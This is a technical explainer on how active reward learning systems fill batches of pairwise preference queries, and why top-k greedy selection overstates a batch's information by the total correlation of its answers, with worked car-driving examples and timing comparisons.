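# Greedy selection of query batches in active reward learning, and why it is suboptimal

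## Learning a reward function from batches of comparisons

Active reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a robot or other automated system learns what a person wants by asking them well-chosen questions. The system tries to learn a reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person likes better. It can then search for the behaviour that scores highest. Many of these systems ask questions in batches, and the simplest way to fill a batch, which researchers call greedy selection, is to score each candidate question by itself and take the highest scorers. Whether that is sensible depends on how much one answer reveals about the reward function and how much a second answer adds to the first.

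Engineers ask people to compare behaviours because other ways of getting a reward function often fail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. How to write the right reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings is unclear, and a rough version often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the designer wanted. Demonstrating the task to the robot can also be difficult. An introductory article from the Stanford AI Lab points out that even an expert drone pilot will not fly a given path as fast as the drone could, and that people struggle to operate robots with more than a few joints.

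### Why people compare instead of scoring

The remaining option is for a person to judge what the robot does. They could score each behaviour, but someone who has just watched a robot arm grasp a cup will find it hard to say whether the grasp deserved a six or a seven out of ten, and harder to use the scale the same way an hour later. A comparison ("do you prefer behaviour A or behaviour B?") needs no scale. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

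The best controlled evidence is older and does not involve robots. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people gave numbers, and others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by ordering consecutive answers. Direct comparisons were faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. The gap in error rates was large for distances between cities (17% against 46%) but small for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%). Some of the time difference may be because the paired format required fewer answers, so the error rates are stronger evidence.

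In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, and it was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. But comparisons alone gave no absolute scale, so the researchers needed the ratings to provide one.

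Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object to comparisons because someone who watches two bad behaviours can at best call them equal, and cannot report that both are bad. They cite a user study in which people found rating less effortful than comparing, and their own rating-based method matched or beat comparison-based ones on simulated robots. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, in *APReL*, which describes a software library for active reward learning, claim that comparing takes less effort than rating, so the question of effort looks open.

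A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so a system needs many answers. The time each answer takes depends on the material. Christiano and colleagues showed clips of one or two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds per query. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants who watched videos of an assistive robot completed only about 41 of the 153 comparisons needed for full coverage within the 30-minute limit, and were severely fatigued. At that rate, an uninformative question wastes most of a minute.

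### A linear model of rewards and answers

To choose questions well, the system needs a model of how answers depend on the reward function. The standard one in robotics appears in Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. A behaviour is a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through. A designer supplies a list of features φ(ξ), numbers that summarise the trajectory. For a simulated car these are distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other vehicle. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

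R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

The weights w are the only unknown. A positive weight on speed means the person likes speed, and a larger weight means speed matters more relative to the other features.

When the person compares trajectories A and B, only the difference in reward matters, and that difference is w·ψ, where

ψ = φ(A) − φ(B)

The vector ψ fully describes a query in the model, so two pairs of videos with the same ψ are equivalent queries, even if they look quite different on screen.

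People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives each answer a probability. Write a = +1 if the person prefers A and a = −1 if the person prefers B. Then

P(a | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a w·ψ))

This is the logistic curve. If the two trajectories are equally good under w, then w·ψ = 0 and the person is equally likely to choose either one. As the gap in reward grows, the person becomes nearly certain to choose the better one. Chess ratings similarly use the gap in points between two players to predict who will win. Christiano and colleagues use this curve with a neural network in place of the weighted sum, and they add a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy questions.

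The system never knows w exactly. It holds a belief p(w), a probability distribution over possible weights, and revises it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

p(w | a) ∝ P(a | w) p(w)

Each answer shifts probability toward the weights w that made it likely. The model treats answers as independent given w, so updating on several answers means multiplying the belief by the likelihood of each. Multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change which option is better, so Biyik and colleagues restrict w to length 1 or less. The belief has no convenient formula, so in practice the system represents it by a large set of weight vectors sampled from it.

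### What one answer is worth

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For the belief it is H(w) = −E[log₂ p(w)], in bits. For an answer that comes out as A with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The value of a query is the mutual information between its answer and w, meaning the expected fall in the entropy of the belief once the answer arrives:

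MI(a; w) = H(w) − E[H(w | a)]

Computed this way the quantity is awkward. The entropy of a belief over many weights is hard to estimate, and the system would have to work out a hypothetical new belief for each answer to each candidate query. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, exploited the fact that mutual information is symmetric. What the answer tells about w equals what w tells about the answer, so

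MI(a; w) = H(a) − E[H(a | w)]

Now every entropy is that of a single two-way answer and can be computed from the current belief. With M weight vectors sampled from that belief, let pᵢ be the probability of answer A under the i-th sample and p̄ the average of the pᵢ. The score is h(p̄) minus the average of the h(pᵢ), where h is the binary entropy. Houlsby and colleagues named this rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

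The two terms measure different things. H(a) is the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would be left if the system already knew w, which is the person's own indecision. Subtracting it matters, as a small example shows. Suppose the belief is split evenly between two reward functions for a car, one that cares only about speed, w = (1, 0), and one that cares only about distance to other cars, w = (0, 1). The system could ask any of three queries:

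| Query | ψ (speed, distance) | P(A), speed only | P(A), distance only | H(a) | E[H(a given w)] | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is faster, B keeps further away | (3, −3) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 bits |
| A and B are the same | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A is faster and keeps further away | (3, 3) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

A system that chooses queries only by how poorly it can predict the answer would rate the first two equally. But in the second, the person is equally likely to pick either option whichever reward function is true, so the answer provides no information. The third is easy to answer but just as uninformative, because both reward functions predict the same reply. Only the first query is informative, because the two reward functions give high probability to different answers. If the person picks A, the belief moves from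 50:50 to about 95:5 in favour of speed, and its entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.28, which matches the 0.72 bits in the table.

An earlier scoring rule, volume removal, gave high scores to questions with uncertain answers, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the person two identical trajectories is an optimal query under that rule. Even when the rule avoids exact copies, it can produce questions nobody can answer, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because they split the range of candidate speeds in half. In their user study, with 15 participants in two simulations and 12 on a physical robot, people rated the mutual-information questions easier to answer in every setting. This advantage depends on the answer model being roughly right about when people hesitate.

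### One round of the batch loop

In its basic form the system asks a single question, updates and starts again. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a current version: the learner draws a random pool of pairwise queries, scores each by BALD, asks the top one and updates its belief before drawing the next pool. The batch version changes one number, the count of queries that go out before the update. In the set-up of Biyik and colleagues (2024), the system first builds a pool of 500,000 candidate queries out of trajectories made by random actions. Each round then runs as follows:

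1. Sample 1,000 weight vectors w from the current belief.
2. Score every query in the pool by its mutual information, using those samples, and keep the 200 best.
3. Choose k = 10 of the 200 as the batch.
4. Send the batch out and collect all ten answers.
5. Update the belief on the ten answers together, and return to step 1.

After the last round, the learned reward function is the average of w under the belief. The batch methods in this set-up differ only in the third step.

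The main reason to use batches is to save time. Steps 1, 2 and 5 are the slow ones, and a batch of ten requires them once instead of ten times. The saving grows when the reward model is slow to fit, as with Gaussian processes, a flexible kind of statistical model that must be refitted on all the data. Batches also mean the person doesn't have to wait after every answer while the computer works out what to ask next. Participants in an earlier robotics study had complained about this wait. Biyik and colleagues measured between 36 and 146 seconds to generate each query one at a time, depending on the task, and about 3 seconds per query in batches of ten.

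That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of batching, because the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of possible trajectories while the batch methods picked from the ready-made pool. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch. The batch methods took three seconds per query, or thirty seconds per batch of ten, and most of that time was presumably spent on sampling and scoring. Choosing single queries from the same pool would then take close to thirty seconds each, so batching would still be roughly ten times faster.

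The other reason to use batches is that they let people answer questions in parallel. If each question depends on the previous answer, only one person can answer at a time. A batch can go to ten people at once, provided they want roughly the same thing from the robot. This matters more for a project that hires contractors to label thousands of pairs than for a household robot with one owner.

A system that works in batches cannot use the answer to one query to choose the next query in the same batch. In the car example, the first query was worth 0.72 bits when the belief was 50:50. Once the person has answered it, the same query is worth only about 0.16 bits, so a system that asks one question at a time would choose a different one. A batch system must choose the tenth query using the same belief as the first, before it has received any of the nine earlier answers. Under that belief, a near-copy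 of the best query scores almost as well as the best query itself.

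## Taking the k highest-scoring queries

Step 3 of the batch loop turns a pool of scored queries into a batch, and top-k selection is the most direct way to do this. The system gives every query q in the pool a score s(q) and sends out the k queries with the highest scores. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, call this greedy selection and describe it as the simplest of their four batch methods. They "conveniently assume" that the answers in a batch are independent, but immediately add that this assumption is not valid.

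### The quantity that top-k selection maximises

Ideally the system would choose the batch whose k answers, taken together, reveal the most about the weights w. That value is the joint mutual information MI(a₁, …, aₖ; w). Top-k selection replaces it with a simpler quantity, the sum of the separate scores:

s(q₁) + s(q₂) + … + s(qₖ)

Among all batches of k different queries, the k highest-scoring queries have the largest sum of scores. If a batch contains a query q and leaves out a query q′ with a higher score, swapping q for q′ raises the sum by s(q′) − s(q), because each of the other terms depends only on its own query and stays the same. A batch with the largest sum allows no such swap, so it must consist of the k highest scorers, up to ties. Top-k selection therefore maximizes this sum exactly, with one sort. It only approximates maximizing the joint value, because the sum equals the joint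 value only under the independence assumption.

The queries must be required to differ, because otherwise the largest sum would come from asking the best query k times. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore add a constraint that no two queries in a batch use the same trajectories. This excludes exact copies, but it still allows two queries that differ only by a very slight change in a car's steering angle.

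### Three meanings of "greedy"

A greedy algorithm builds a solution one piece at a time, always adding the piece that raises the objective most and never changing an earlier choice. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) points out that when the objective is a sum of separate scores, the algorithm picks the k highest-scoring queries, because each query adds the same amount whatever is already in the batch. Taking the top k is therefore accurately called "greedy selection".

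The same algorithm gives a different batch when the objective is the joint mutual information. This version is called sequential greedy selection, and Kirsch and his co-authors recommend it for choosing which images a person should label. It starts with an empty batch and repeatedly adds the query from the pool that gives the batch the highest joint mutual information, until the batch has k queries. The first query is the same as under top-k selection, but later ones differ because a query that resembles one already in the batch adds little to the joint mutual information. In the earlier car example, a near-copy of the 0.72-bit query scores almost 0.72 bits under top-k selection but adds only about 0.16 bits under sequential greedy selection.

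Researchers also use "greedy" for systems that don't use batches. Bıyık and colleagues explain in the APReL paper that planning a whole sequence of questions, with each one depending on the earlier answers, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Existing methods therefore choose each question by looking only at the belief that will follow its answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, the robot asks the query with the highest mutual information under its current belief, then updates that belief from the answers before choosing again. Such a system is greedy over time because it never asks a slightly less informative question now to set up a much better one later.

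The table compares how each procedure scores a candidate query q₂ when it has already chosen q₁.

| Procedure | Score of q₂ | Has the person answered q₁? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k selection | MI(a₂; w) under the old belief | No |
| Sequential greedy selection | MI(a₁, a₂; w) under the old belief | No |
| One query at a time | MI(a₂; w) under the belief updated on a₁ | Yes |

Sequential greedy selection accounts for overlap between queries by averaging over the answers the person might give, but it can't adapt later queries to the actual answers. If the person turns out to care mostly about speed, a good next question might set speed against staying in lane. If they care mostly about distance from other cars, a different question would be better. A system that asks one query at a time can choose between these questions based on earlier answers, but a batch system has to choose one that is useful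 on average.

Using "greedy" for both procedures causes confusion because results about one may not apply to the other. Kirsch and his co-authors prove that sequential greedy selection on the joint value always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible joint value. Someone who reads "greedy" in a robotics paper could easily misapply this guarantee to top-k selection. The word's meaning can even change within a paper. Biyik and colleagues use "greedy selection" for the top-k rule, but later write that their preferred method adds queries "greedily", meaning one at a time with a penalty for similarity.

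### Why the rule is attractive

Almost all the computation in top-k selection goes into scoring the queries. With a pool of 500,000 queries and 1,000 sampled weight vectors, the system evaluates the logistic curve 500 million times. Sorting the scores afterwards takes only about ten million comparisons. Batch size hardly affects the total, since a larger batch just takes more queries from the same sorted list.

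The rule also works with any other score that gives each query a number. Bıyık and Sadigh used it with volume removal in 2018, and Biyik and colleagues used it with mutual information in 2024. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (Jung, Salehi and Schmeink, 2026) lists several more scores from classification, including the entropy of the predicted answer and the margin between the two most likely answers. When the reward model is a neural network, a common choice is the variance of predictions across an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same data, which Christiano and colleagues used. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the most common uncertainty-based score, and information gain as the state of the art for reward models with fewer parameters.

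A joint method needs either a model of how the answers depend on each other or a measure of distance between queries, as well as a score for each query. With a linear reward model, the distance between two ψ vectors is an obvious candidate, but it depends on the units of the features. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second changes which queries count as close. A neural network that takes in raw video has no ready-made ψ, so the designer has to find another representation to measure distance in.

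Top-k selection also requires no tuning beyond the choice of k, which every batch method needs. The preferred method of Biyik and colleagues has one parameter for how quickly similarity falls with distance and another for how much weight to give the scores relative to diversity. They set the weight to 1 and chose the other by a rule of thumb based on the typical spacing of random points. Hu and Mussmann (2025) argue in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* that proper tuning is infeasible in active learning, because each setting would require its own set of human answers and the purpose is to collect few. This seems a fair point in favour of top-k selection, but it applies less to some alternatives, such as successive elimination, a heuristic in the 2018 paper that needs only a distance measure and the size of a shortlist.

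The rule is probably popular partly for historical reasons. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes how it spread among people who train neural networks. Retraining a network after each new label took a lot of computation, and researchers assumed that one more label rarely changed the network much. The scores would then barely change either, and the second-best query would still be a good choice after the best one was labeled. So they used scores intended for choosing one item to choose whole batches. The paper's measurements contradict the assumption that one more label rarely changes much.

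### Exact search is out of reach

The strongest argument for some kind of shortcut is the number of possible batches. Biyik and colleagues first cut the pool from 500,000 queries to 200, and even then there are

C(200, 10) ≈ 2.25 × 10¹⁶

ways to choose ten. A computer that evaluated a million batches per second would need about 700 years to find the best one, and the system needs a new batch every round. A million per second is also optimistic. Ten two-way answers can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and the joint mutual information of a single batch requires the probability of each pattern under each of the 1,000 sampled weight vectors. Without the cut to 200, the number of batches is about 2.7 × 10⁵⁰.

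The number of possible batches grows very quickly with batch size. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses batches of 50 because labels often take too long to arrive for asking one question per round to be practical. Choosing 50 queries from a shortlist of 200 allows about 4.5 × 10⁴⁷ batches.

But nobody needs the exact best batch, so these numbers only show that some approximation is necessary. They don't justify choosing top-k selection over other approximations. That would require top-k selection to use noticeably less compute than methods that take some account of the overlap between queries.

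### What top-k selection saves in practice

Bıyık and Sadigh compared the average time per query, in seconds, for top-k selection, three simple heuristics that spread the batch out, and a method that synthesises one query at a time. They used batches of ten on five simulated tasks.

| Method | Driver | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Swimmer | Tosser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 79.2 | 177.4 | 96.4 | 188.9 | 149.3 |
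| Top-k | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Medoids | 5.7 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Boundary medoids | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Successive elimination | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Top-k selection is barely faster than the heuristics. It averages 4.24 seconds per query over the five tasks, and the heuristics average between 4.26 and 4.40. The largest gap on any task is 0.3 seconds per query, or three seconds for the whole batch. On Tosser, two of the heuristics have shorter times than top-k selection. They can't actually be faster, because every heuristic starts from the same scored list and then does extra work on it, so differences of this size are probably timing noise.

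The four batch methods take similar amounts of time because they share the slowest steps: drawing the same weight samples and scoring the same 500,000 queries. The heuristics then keep the 200 highest-scoring queries and compare them with each other. This involves only 19,900 pairs, far fewer than the 500 million evaluations needed for scoring. Newer timings from Biyik and colleagues (2024) fit this explanation. Every batch method they tested, including more sophisticated ones, took between 2.85 and 3.70 seconds per query.

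The person's time matters too. The contractors who compared short clips for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per answer. If a heuristic takes three extra seconds per batch and spares the person even one redundant question, it saves about as much time as it uses.

Top-k selection is between 15 and 50 times faster than the one-at-a-time method, but all the batch methods get the same speed-up, so it is not evidence for top-k selection in particular. Part of the speed-up arises because only the one-at-a-time method had to search a continuous space, a mismatch that also affects the 2024 timings.

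If scoring takes most of the time, scoring fewer queries can make selection faster. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) identifies evaluating the pool as the computational bottleneck and avoids it by constructing queries directly in a continuous space. In the 2018 timings, this kind of synthesis was the slower option. Searching over a simulated robot's actions, as in 2018, may be harder than the problems in the 2026 paper, most of which did not involve a robot.

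#### Where the saving is large

Top-k selection is much faster than methods that estimate a batch's joint value. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues timed the selection of a batch from 10,000 images with ten classes, excluding network training. Top-k selection took 0.2 seconds whether the batch had 10, 100 or 500 images. BatchBALD, the sequential greedy method, took 566 seconds for 10 images and 29,984 seconds, more than eight hours, for 500. BADGE, which clusters the images by their likely effect on the network, took between 9 and 409 seconds.

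These figures probably overstate the computation needed for reward learning. Much of BatchBALD's computation comes from the number of possible label patterns, which is 10¹⁰ for ten images with ten classes. BatchBALD enumerates the patterns for about the first four images and samples 10,000 of them after that. Ten comparisons have only 1,024 patterns of answers, so the system could enumerate them all. The computation still grows with the size of the pool, but a shortlist of 200 avoids most of that growth.

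Hu and Mussmann's method also builds the batch one item at a time. It generates plausible answers for the items already chosen and updates the model on them before choosing the next. They calculate that this multiplies the computation needed for top-k selection by the batch size times the number of sets of generated answers, a factor that could be a hundred or so. The delay may grow by much less, because much of the extra work can run in parallel and updating a simple model on one more answer takes little computation.

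Even for images, though, there is a fast alternative. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues add random noise to the scores before taking the top k, which makes a whole cluster of similar items less likely to be selected. This also took 0.2 seconds at every batch size. They conclude that "there is no reason to use top-K batch acquisition in practice". Hu and Mussmann, however, found that the noisy version was not as effective without tuning. The two groups disagree about how well it learns, but neither claims that it is slow.

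### How widespread the rule is

Active learning researchers regularly describe top-k selection as standard. In 2021, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues called it the most commonly used batch rule. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) lists it and the version with random noise as the two most widely used. Hu and Mussmann call it a common approach, and Jung and colleagues define batch selection with a formula that takes the top b points.

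Most of these statements concern classification, and several come from people proposing a replacement, who have some incentive to present top-k selection as standard practice. Papers that use the rule in passing are better evidence that it is common. *CLARIFY* (2025), on reinforcement learning from preferences, focuses on an earlier stage that favours pairs of clips a person can easily tell apart. It then follows earlier work in choosing, from the remaining pairs, those with the highest disagreement. *UBP2* (2026) ranks candidate pairs from all of the robot's past experience, using a score that combines predicted preference with uncertainty about the reward. Ranking a larger pool makes the system less likely to miss a very informative pair, but presumably also puts more near-copies at the top of the list.

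Some recent systems select queries differently. *LEMUR* (2026) draws its queries at random by default. It also tests a top-k variant that takes the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed, but the gain over random selection was modest. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), which learns what a controller should optimise, adds the highest-scoring pairs in each round, but its selection considers the diversity of the trajectories as well as uncertainty, so it isn't pure top-k selection. In work on language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) selects first by the model's uncertainty and then by the gap in predicted reward. Ranking queries by separate scores is therefore common in current reward learning, though designers often combine it with something else.

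The APReL library offers top-k selection, under the name "greedy", as one of five ways to fill a batch. The other four first take a longer list of top scorers and then choose a varied subset, so a user can switch from top-k selection to one of them without changing the scores or the belief. Bıyık and colleagues include top-k selection but warn against it in the same paper, because they expect it to produce batches of nearly identical queries, most of which become redundant once the person has answered one of them.

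## What the independence assumption leaves out

Top-k selection assumes that the answers in a batch are independent, which Biyik and colleagues concede is "not a valid assumption". Their own answer model also treats answers as independent, but in a different sense from the one top-k selection needs, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Independence before and after w is known

In the answer model, a person's choice depends on the weights w, the two trajectories and chance, and chance acts afresh on every query. If the system already knew w, learning the answer to one query would not help it predict the answer to another. This is conditional independence:

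P(a₁, a₂ | w) = P(a₁ | w) P(a₂ | w)

It is what allows the system to update on a whole batch by multiplying likelihoods. Top-k selection needs the answers to be independent under the current belief, while w is still unknown:

P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁) P(a₂)

The probabilities in this equation are averages over the system's belief about the weights w, and the average of a product is usually not the product of the averages. In the earlier car example, the belief is split evenly between a person who cares only about speed and one who cares only about distance. Suppose the system asks the same speed-against-distance query twice. The person who cares about speed chooses A both times with probability of about 91%, and the person who cares about distance almost never does, so the average is about 45%. If the answers were independent, it would be 25%, because each answer is equally likely to be A or B. The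 answers are dependent because the first is evidence about w, which changes the prediction for the second.

Reward learning relies on this dependence. If all the answers in the pool were independent while w was unknown, the system could ask about a thousand pairs of trajectories and still be no better at predicting the person's choice on the next pair. The assumption can hold for a particular batch, for instance when each query concerns a different weight and the system's beliefs about those weights are unrelated, but not for the whole pool if anything learned from one query carries over to another.

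### How far the sum overshoots

The error in the summed score has an exact expression, and deriving it takes four steps.

1. By the formula for the value of one answer, the sum of the separate scores is

   Σ MI(aᵢ; w) = Σ H(aᵢ) − Σ E[H(aᵢ | w)]

2. The same formula applied to the whole batch gives the joint value:

   MI(a₁, …, aₖ; w) = H(a₁, …, aₖ) − E[H(a₁, …, aₖ | w)]

3. Given w, the answers are independent, and the entropy of independent answers is the sum of their entropies. The last term in step 2 therefore equals Σ E[H(aᵢ | w)], which is also the last term in step 1.

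4. Subtracting the joint value from the sum cancels those terms and leaves

   Σ MI(aᵢ; w) − MI(a₁, …, aₖ; w) = Σ H(aᵢ) − H(a₁, …, aₖ)

The right-hand side is the total correlation of the answers, which measures how far they are from being independent. It is never negative, and is zero only if the answers are independent under the current belief. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) prove this identity in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*. Kirsch and colleagues had already proved in the BatchBALD paper that the sum is never below the joint value. Top-k selection can therefore overestimate a batch's value but never underestimate it, if the answer model is right.

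For two answers, the total correlation is the mutual information between them, MI(a₁; a₂). The lecture *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* shows that this is also how much one query's score falls, on average, once the system has the answer to the other. In the car example, the score falls from 0.72 to about 0.16 bits, so the two answers share 0.56 bits. Top-k selection scores the pair at 1.45 bits, but the pair provides only 0.89.

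Kirsch and colleagues explain this with overlapping areas. Each answer covers part of what there is to know about w, and the joint value is the total area covered. Adding the separate areas counts each region once for every answer that covers it.

With more than two answers, subtracting the overlap of each pair is not enough to correct the sum of the separate scores. For example, if a batch contains three copies of a question that splits the belief evenly and gets an error-free answer, the separate scores add up to 3 bits. The three pairwise overlaps also add up to 3 bits, so subtracting them leaves 0, although the batch is worth 1 bit. *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (Kirsch, 2023) reports the same problem on images of handwritten digits, where a score that subtracted only pairwise overlaps became negative as the batch grew, and the method then preferred uninformative images.

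#### If the answers share their errors

Step 3 depends on the answer model, and people's answers can violate it. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of confusing which button stands for which option, which would reverse all their answers in the batch. Take two queries about unrelated weights, each splitting the belief evenly. Each is worth 0.531 bits by itself, so the sum is 1.062 bits. This is lower than the joint value of 1.531 bits. The two answers are either both right or both wrong, so comparing them shows reliably whether the person's two underlying preferences match. Standard answer models leave out mistakes of this kind, so a method that maximises the joint value under a standard model would also miss this extra information.

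### The 2018 and 2024 objectives

The two papers that describe top-k selection for reward learning don't write the value of a batch in the same way. Bıyık and Sadigh wrote it in 2018 as

H(a₁, …, aₖ | w)

which is the entropy of the answers conditional on w. Read literally, this objective needs no further independence assumption. Given w the answers are independent, so the expression is exactly the sum of the separate terms H(aᵢ | w), and taking the k queries with the largest terms maximises it.

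It would also be a poor objective, because H(a | w) measures only the person's indecision. A batch of ten queries with nearly tied options would score close to the maximum but teach the system almost nothing.

This is probably a problem with the notation and not with what Bıyık and Sadigh meant. They call the batch problem computationally hard, which it would not be if the objective were a sum of separate terms. The score they give for a single query also points to a different quantity. It is the smaller of the two volumes that the possible answers would remove from the belief. With the logistic answer model, this equals

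min(p̄, 1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the probability of answer A averaged over the belief. This score is highest at p̄ = 0.5 and falls on either side, so it ranks queries in the same order as H(a), the entropy of the answer when w is unknown. The matching objective for a batch would be H(a₁, …, aₖ), without the condition on w. Replacing that with the sum of the separate entropies overstates it by the total correlation.

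In 2024 Biyik and colleagues defined the value of a batch as the joint mutual information, H(w) − E[H(w | a₁, …, aₖ)]. This subtracts the person's indecision, so near-ties no longer score well. The subtracted term is the same whether queries are scored jointly or separately and summed, so the independence assumption still overstates the batch's value because of overlap, by exactly as many bits as under joint entropy. However, a method that accounts for overlap can now maximise a sensible quantity. Under the 2018 objective with w unknown, ten different near-ties would still score very highly as a batch, since their answers are nearly independent coin flips.

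### One weight with eight possible values

A small example shows how the summed score can prefer the wrong batch. Suppose the system knows everything about a passenger except how many metres of distance from the next car they would give up for one extra metre per second of speed. This value is a whole number from 1 to 8, with all eight equally likely. Each query asks whether the passenger would give up a certain distance for the extra speed. If the distance is 4.5 metres, passengers with values from 5 to 8 accept and the others refuse. This query is called the 4–4 cut because it separates the lower four values from the upper four. A query with 3.5 metres is the 3–5 cut, and so on. For now, assume the passenger makes no mistakes.

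If answers contain no mistakes, a query's score is the entropy of its answer, which is 1 bit for the 4–4 cut, 0.954 bits for 3–5, and 0.811 bits for 2–6 or 6–2. Two different cuts divide the eight values into three groups, and their joint score is the entropy of the passenger's group.

| Batch | Groups | Sum of scores | Joint value | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–4 twice | 4, 4 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
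| 4–4 and 3–5 | 3, 1, 4 | 1.954 | 1.406 | 0.549 |
| 4–4 and 2–6 | 2, 2, 4 | 1.811 | 1.500 | 0.311 |
| 3–5 and 6–2 | 3, 3, 2 | 1.766 | 1.561 | 0.204 |

The summed score ranks these four batches in exactly the reverse of the correct order. The 4–4 and 3–5 cuts are each close to an even split, but they disagree only about passengers whose value is 4. Half the time the passenger accepts 4.5 metres, so the system already knows they would accept 3.5 metres. The other half of the time, the 3–5 cut separates one remaining value from the other three, which is worth 0.811 bits. On average, the 3–5 cut therefore adds 0.406 bits to the 4–4 cut, less than half its separate score.

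The 1–7 cut has the lowest score in the pool, 0.544 bits, but it adds as much information to the 4–4 cut as the 3–5 cut does, 0.406 bits, because both pairs produce groups of sizes 1, 3 and 4. Top-k selection would still never choose the 1–7 cut over the 3–5 cut.

A batch can have both a high summed score and a high joint value. The 3–5 and 5–3 cuts have a high sum, 1.909 bits, and divide the values into groups of 3, 2 and 3, so their joint value is 1.561 bits, the highest possible for two cuts. But the summed score doesn't measure overlap, so a batch with a high sum may have a lot of it or a little. From the pool of seven cuts, top-k selection takes 4–4 and one of its two neighbours, and gets 1.406 of the available 1.561 bits, or 90%.

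### Asking a noisy question twice

Asking the same question again is useful only if the passenger can make errors, because the second answer then checks the first. Suppose the passenger gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each query. The 4–4 cut now gives 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits. If it is asked twice, the answers match 82% of the time, and their joint entropy is 1.680 bits. The passenger's errors account for 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits of that, which leaves 0.742 bits of information about the weight. The repeat therefore adds 0.211 bits.

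Two unrelated questions that each split the belief evenly would together yield 1.062 bits. No two of the seven cuts are unrelated, because they all divide the range of the same number. To reach that total, the second question would have to be about something else, such as whether the passenger likes to stay in lane.

| Error rate | Asked once | Same question twice | Two unrelated questions | Value of the repeat relative to the first answer |
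|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.742 | 1.062 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0.332 | 0.377 | 76% |
| 40% | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 96% |

As errors become more common, repeating a question becomes almost as useful as asking a new one. When someone is right only 60% of the time, the first answer leaves nearly all of the original uncertainty for the second to reduce. Errors also make near-copies less wasteful. With 10% errors, the batch that top-k selection picks from the seven cuts provides 0.851 bits and the best pair provides 0.896, so top-k selection gets 95% as much information as the best pair, up from 90% without errors.

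A method that maximises the joint value may therefore select the same query twice. Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, regard this as a defect. In their toy classification problem with a single input x, the joint mutual information of a batch of two is highest when both points are at x = 1, where the labels are noisy. They argue that the joint score does not separate uncertainty that more data could remove from noise that more data cannot remove. Their alternative measures the model's uncertainty about the label probabilities and ignores noise in the labels themselves. In its exact form, it gives a repeated query the lowest possible score, however noisy the labels are.

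This objection seems too strong if the aim is to learn as much as possible about w. With a 10% error rate, repeating the best question adds 0.211 bits, so a rule that forbids repeats would lose information whenever the alternative is an unrelated question that adds less. Ober and colleagues got better accuracy with their score than with joint mutual information over five runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. But their score was also slightly better when they acquired one image at a time, where no batch could contain a repeat, so some of the improvement must have another cause.

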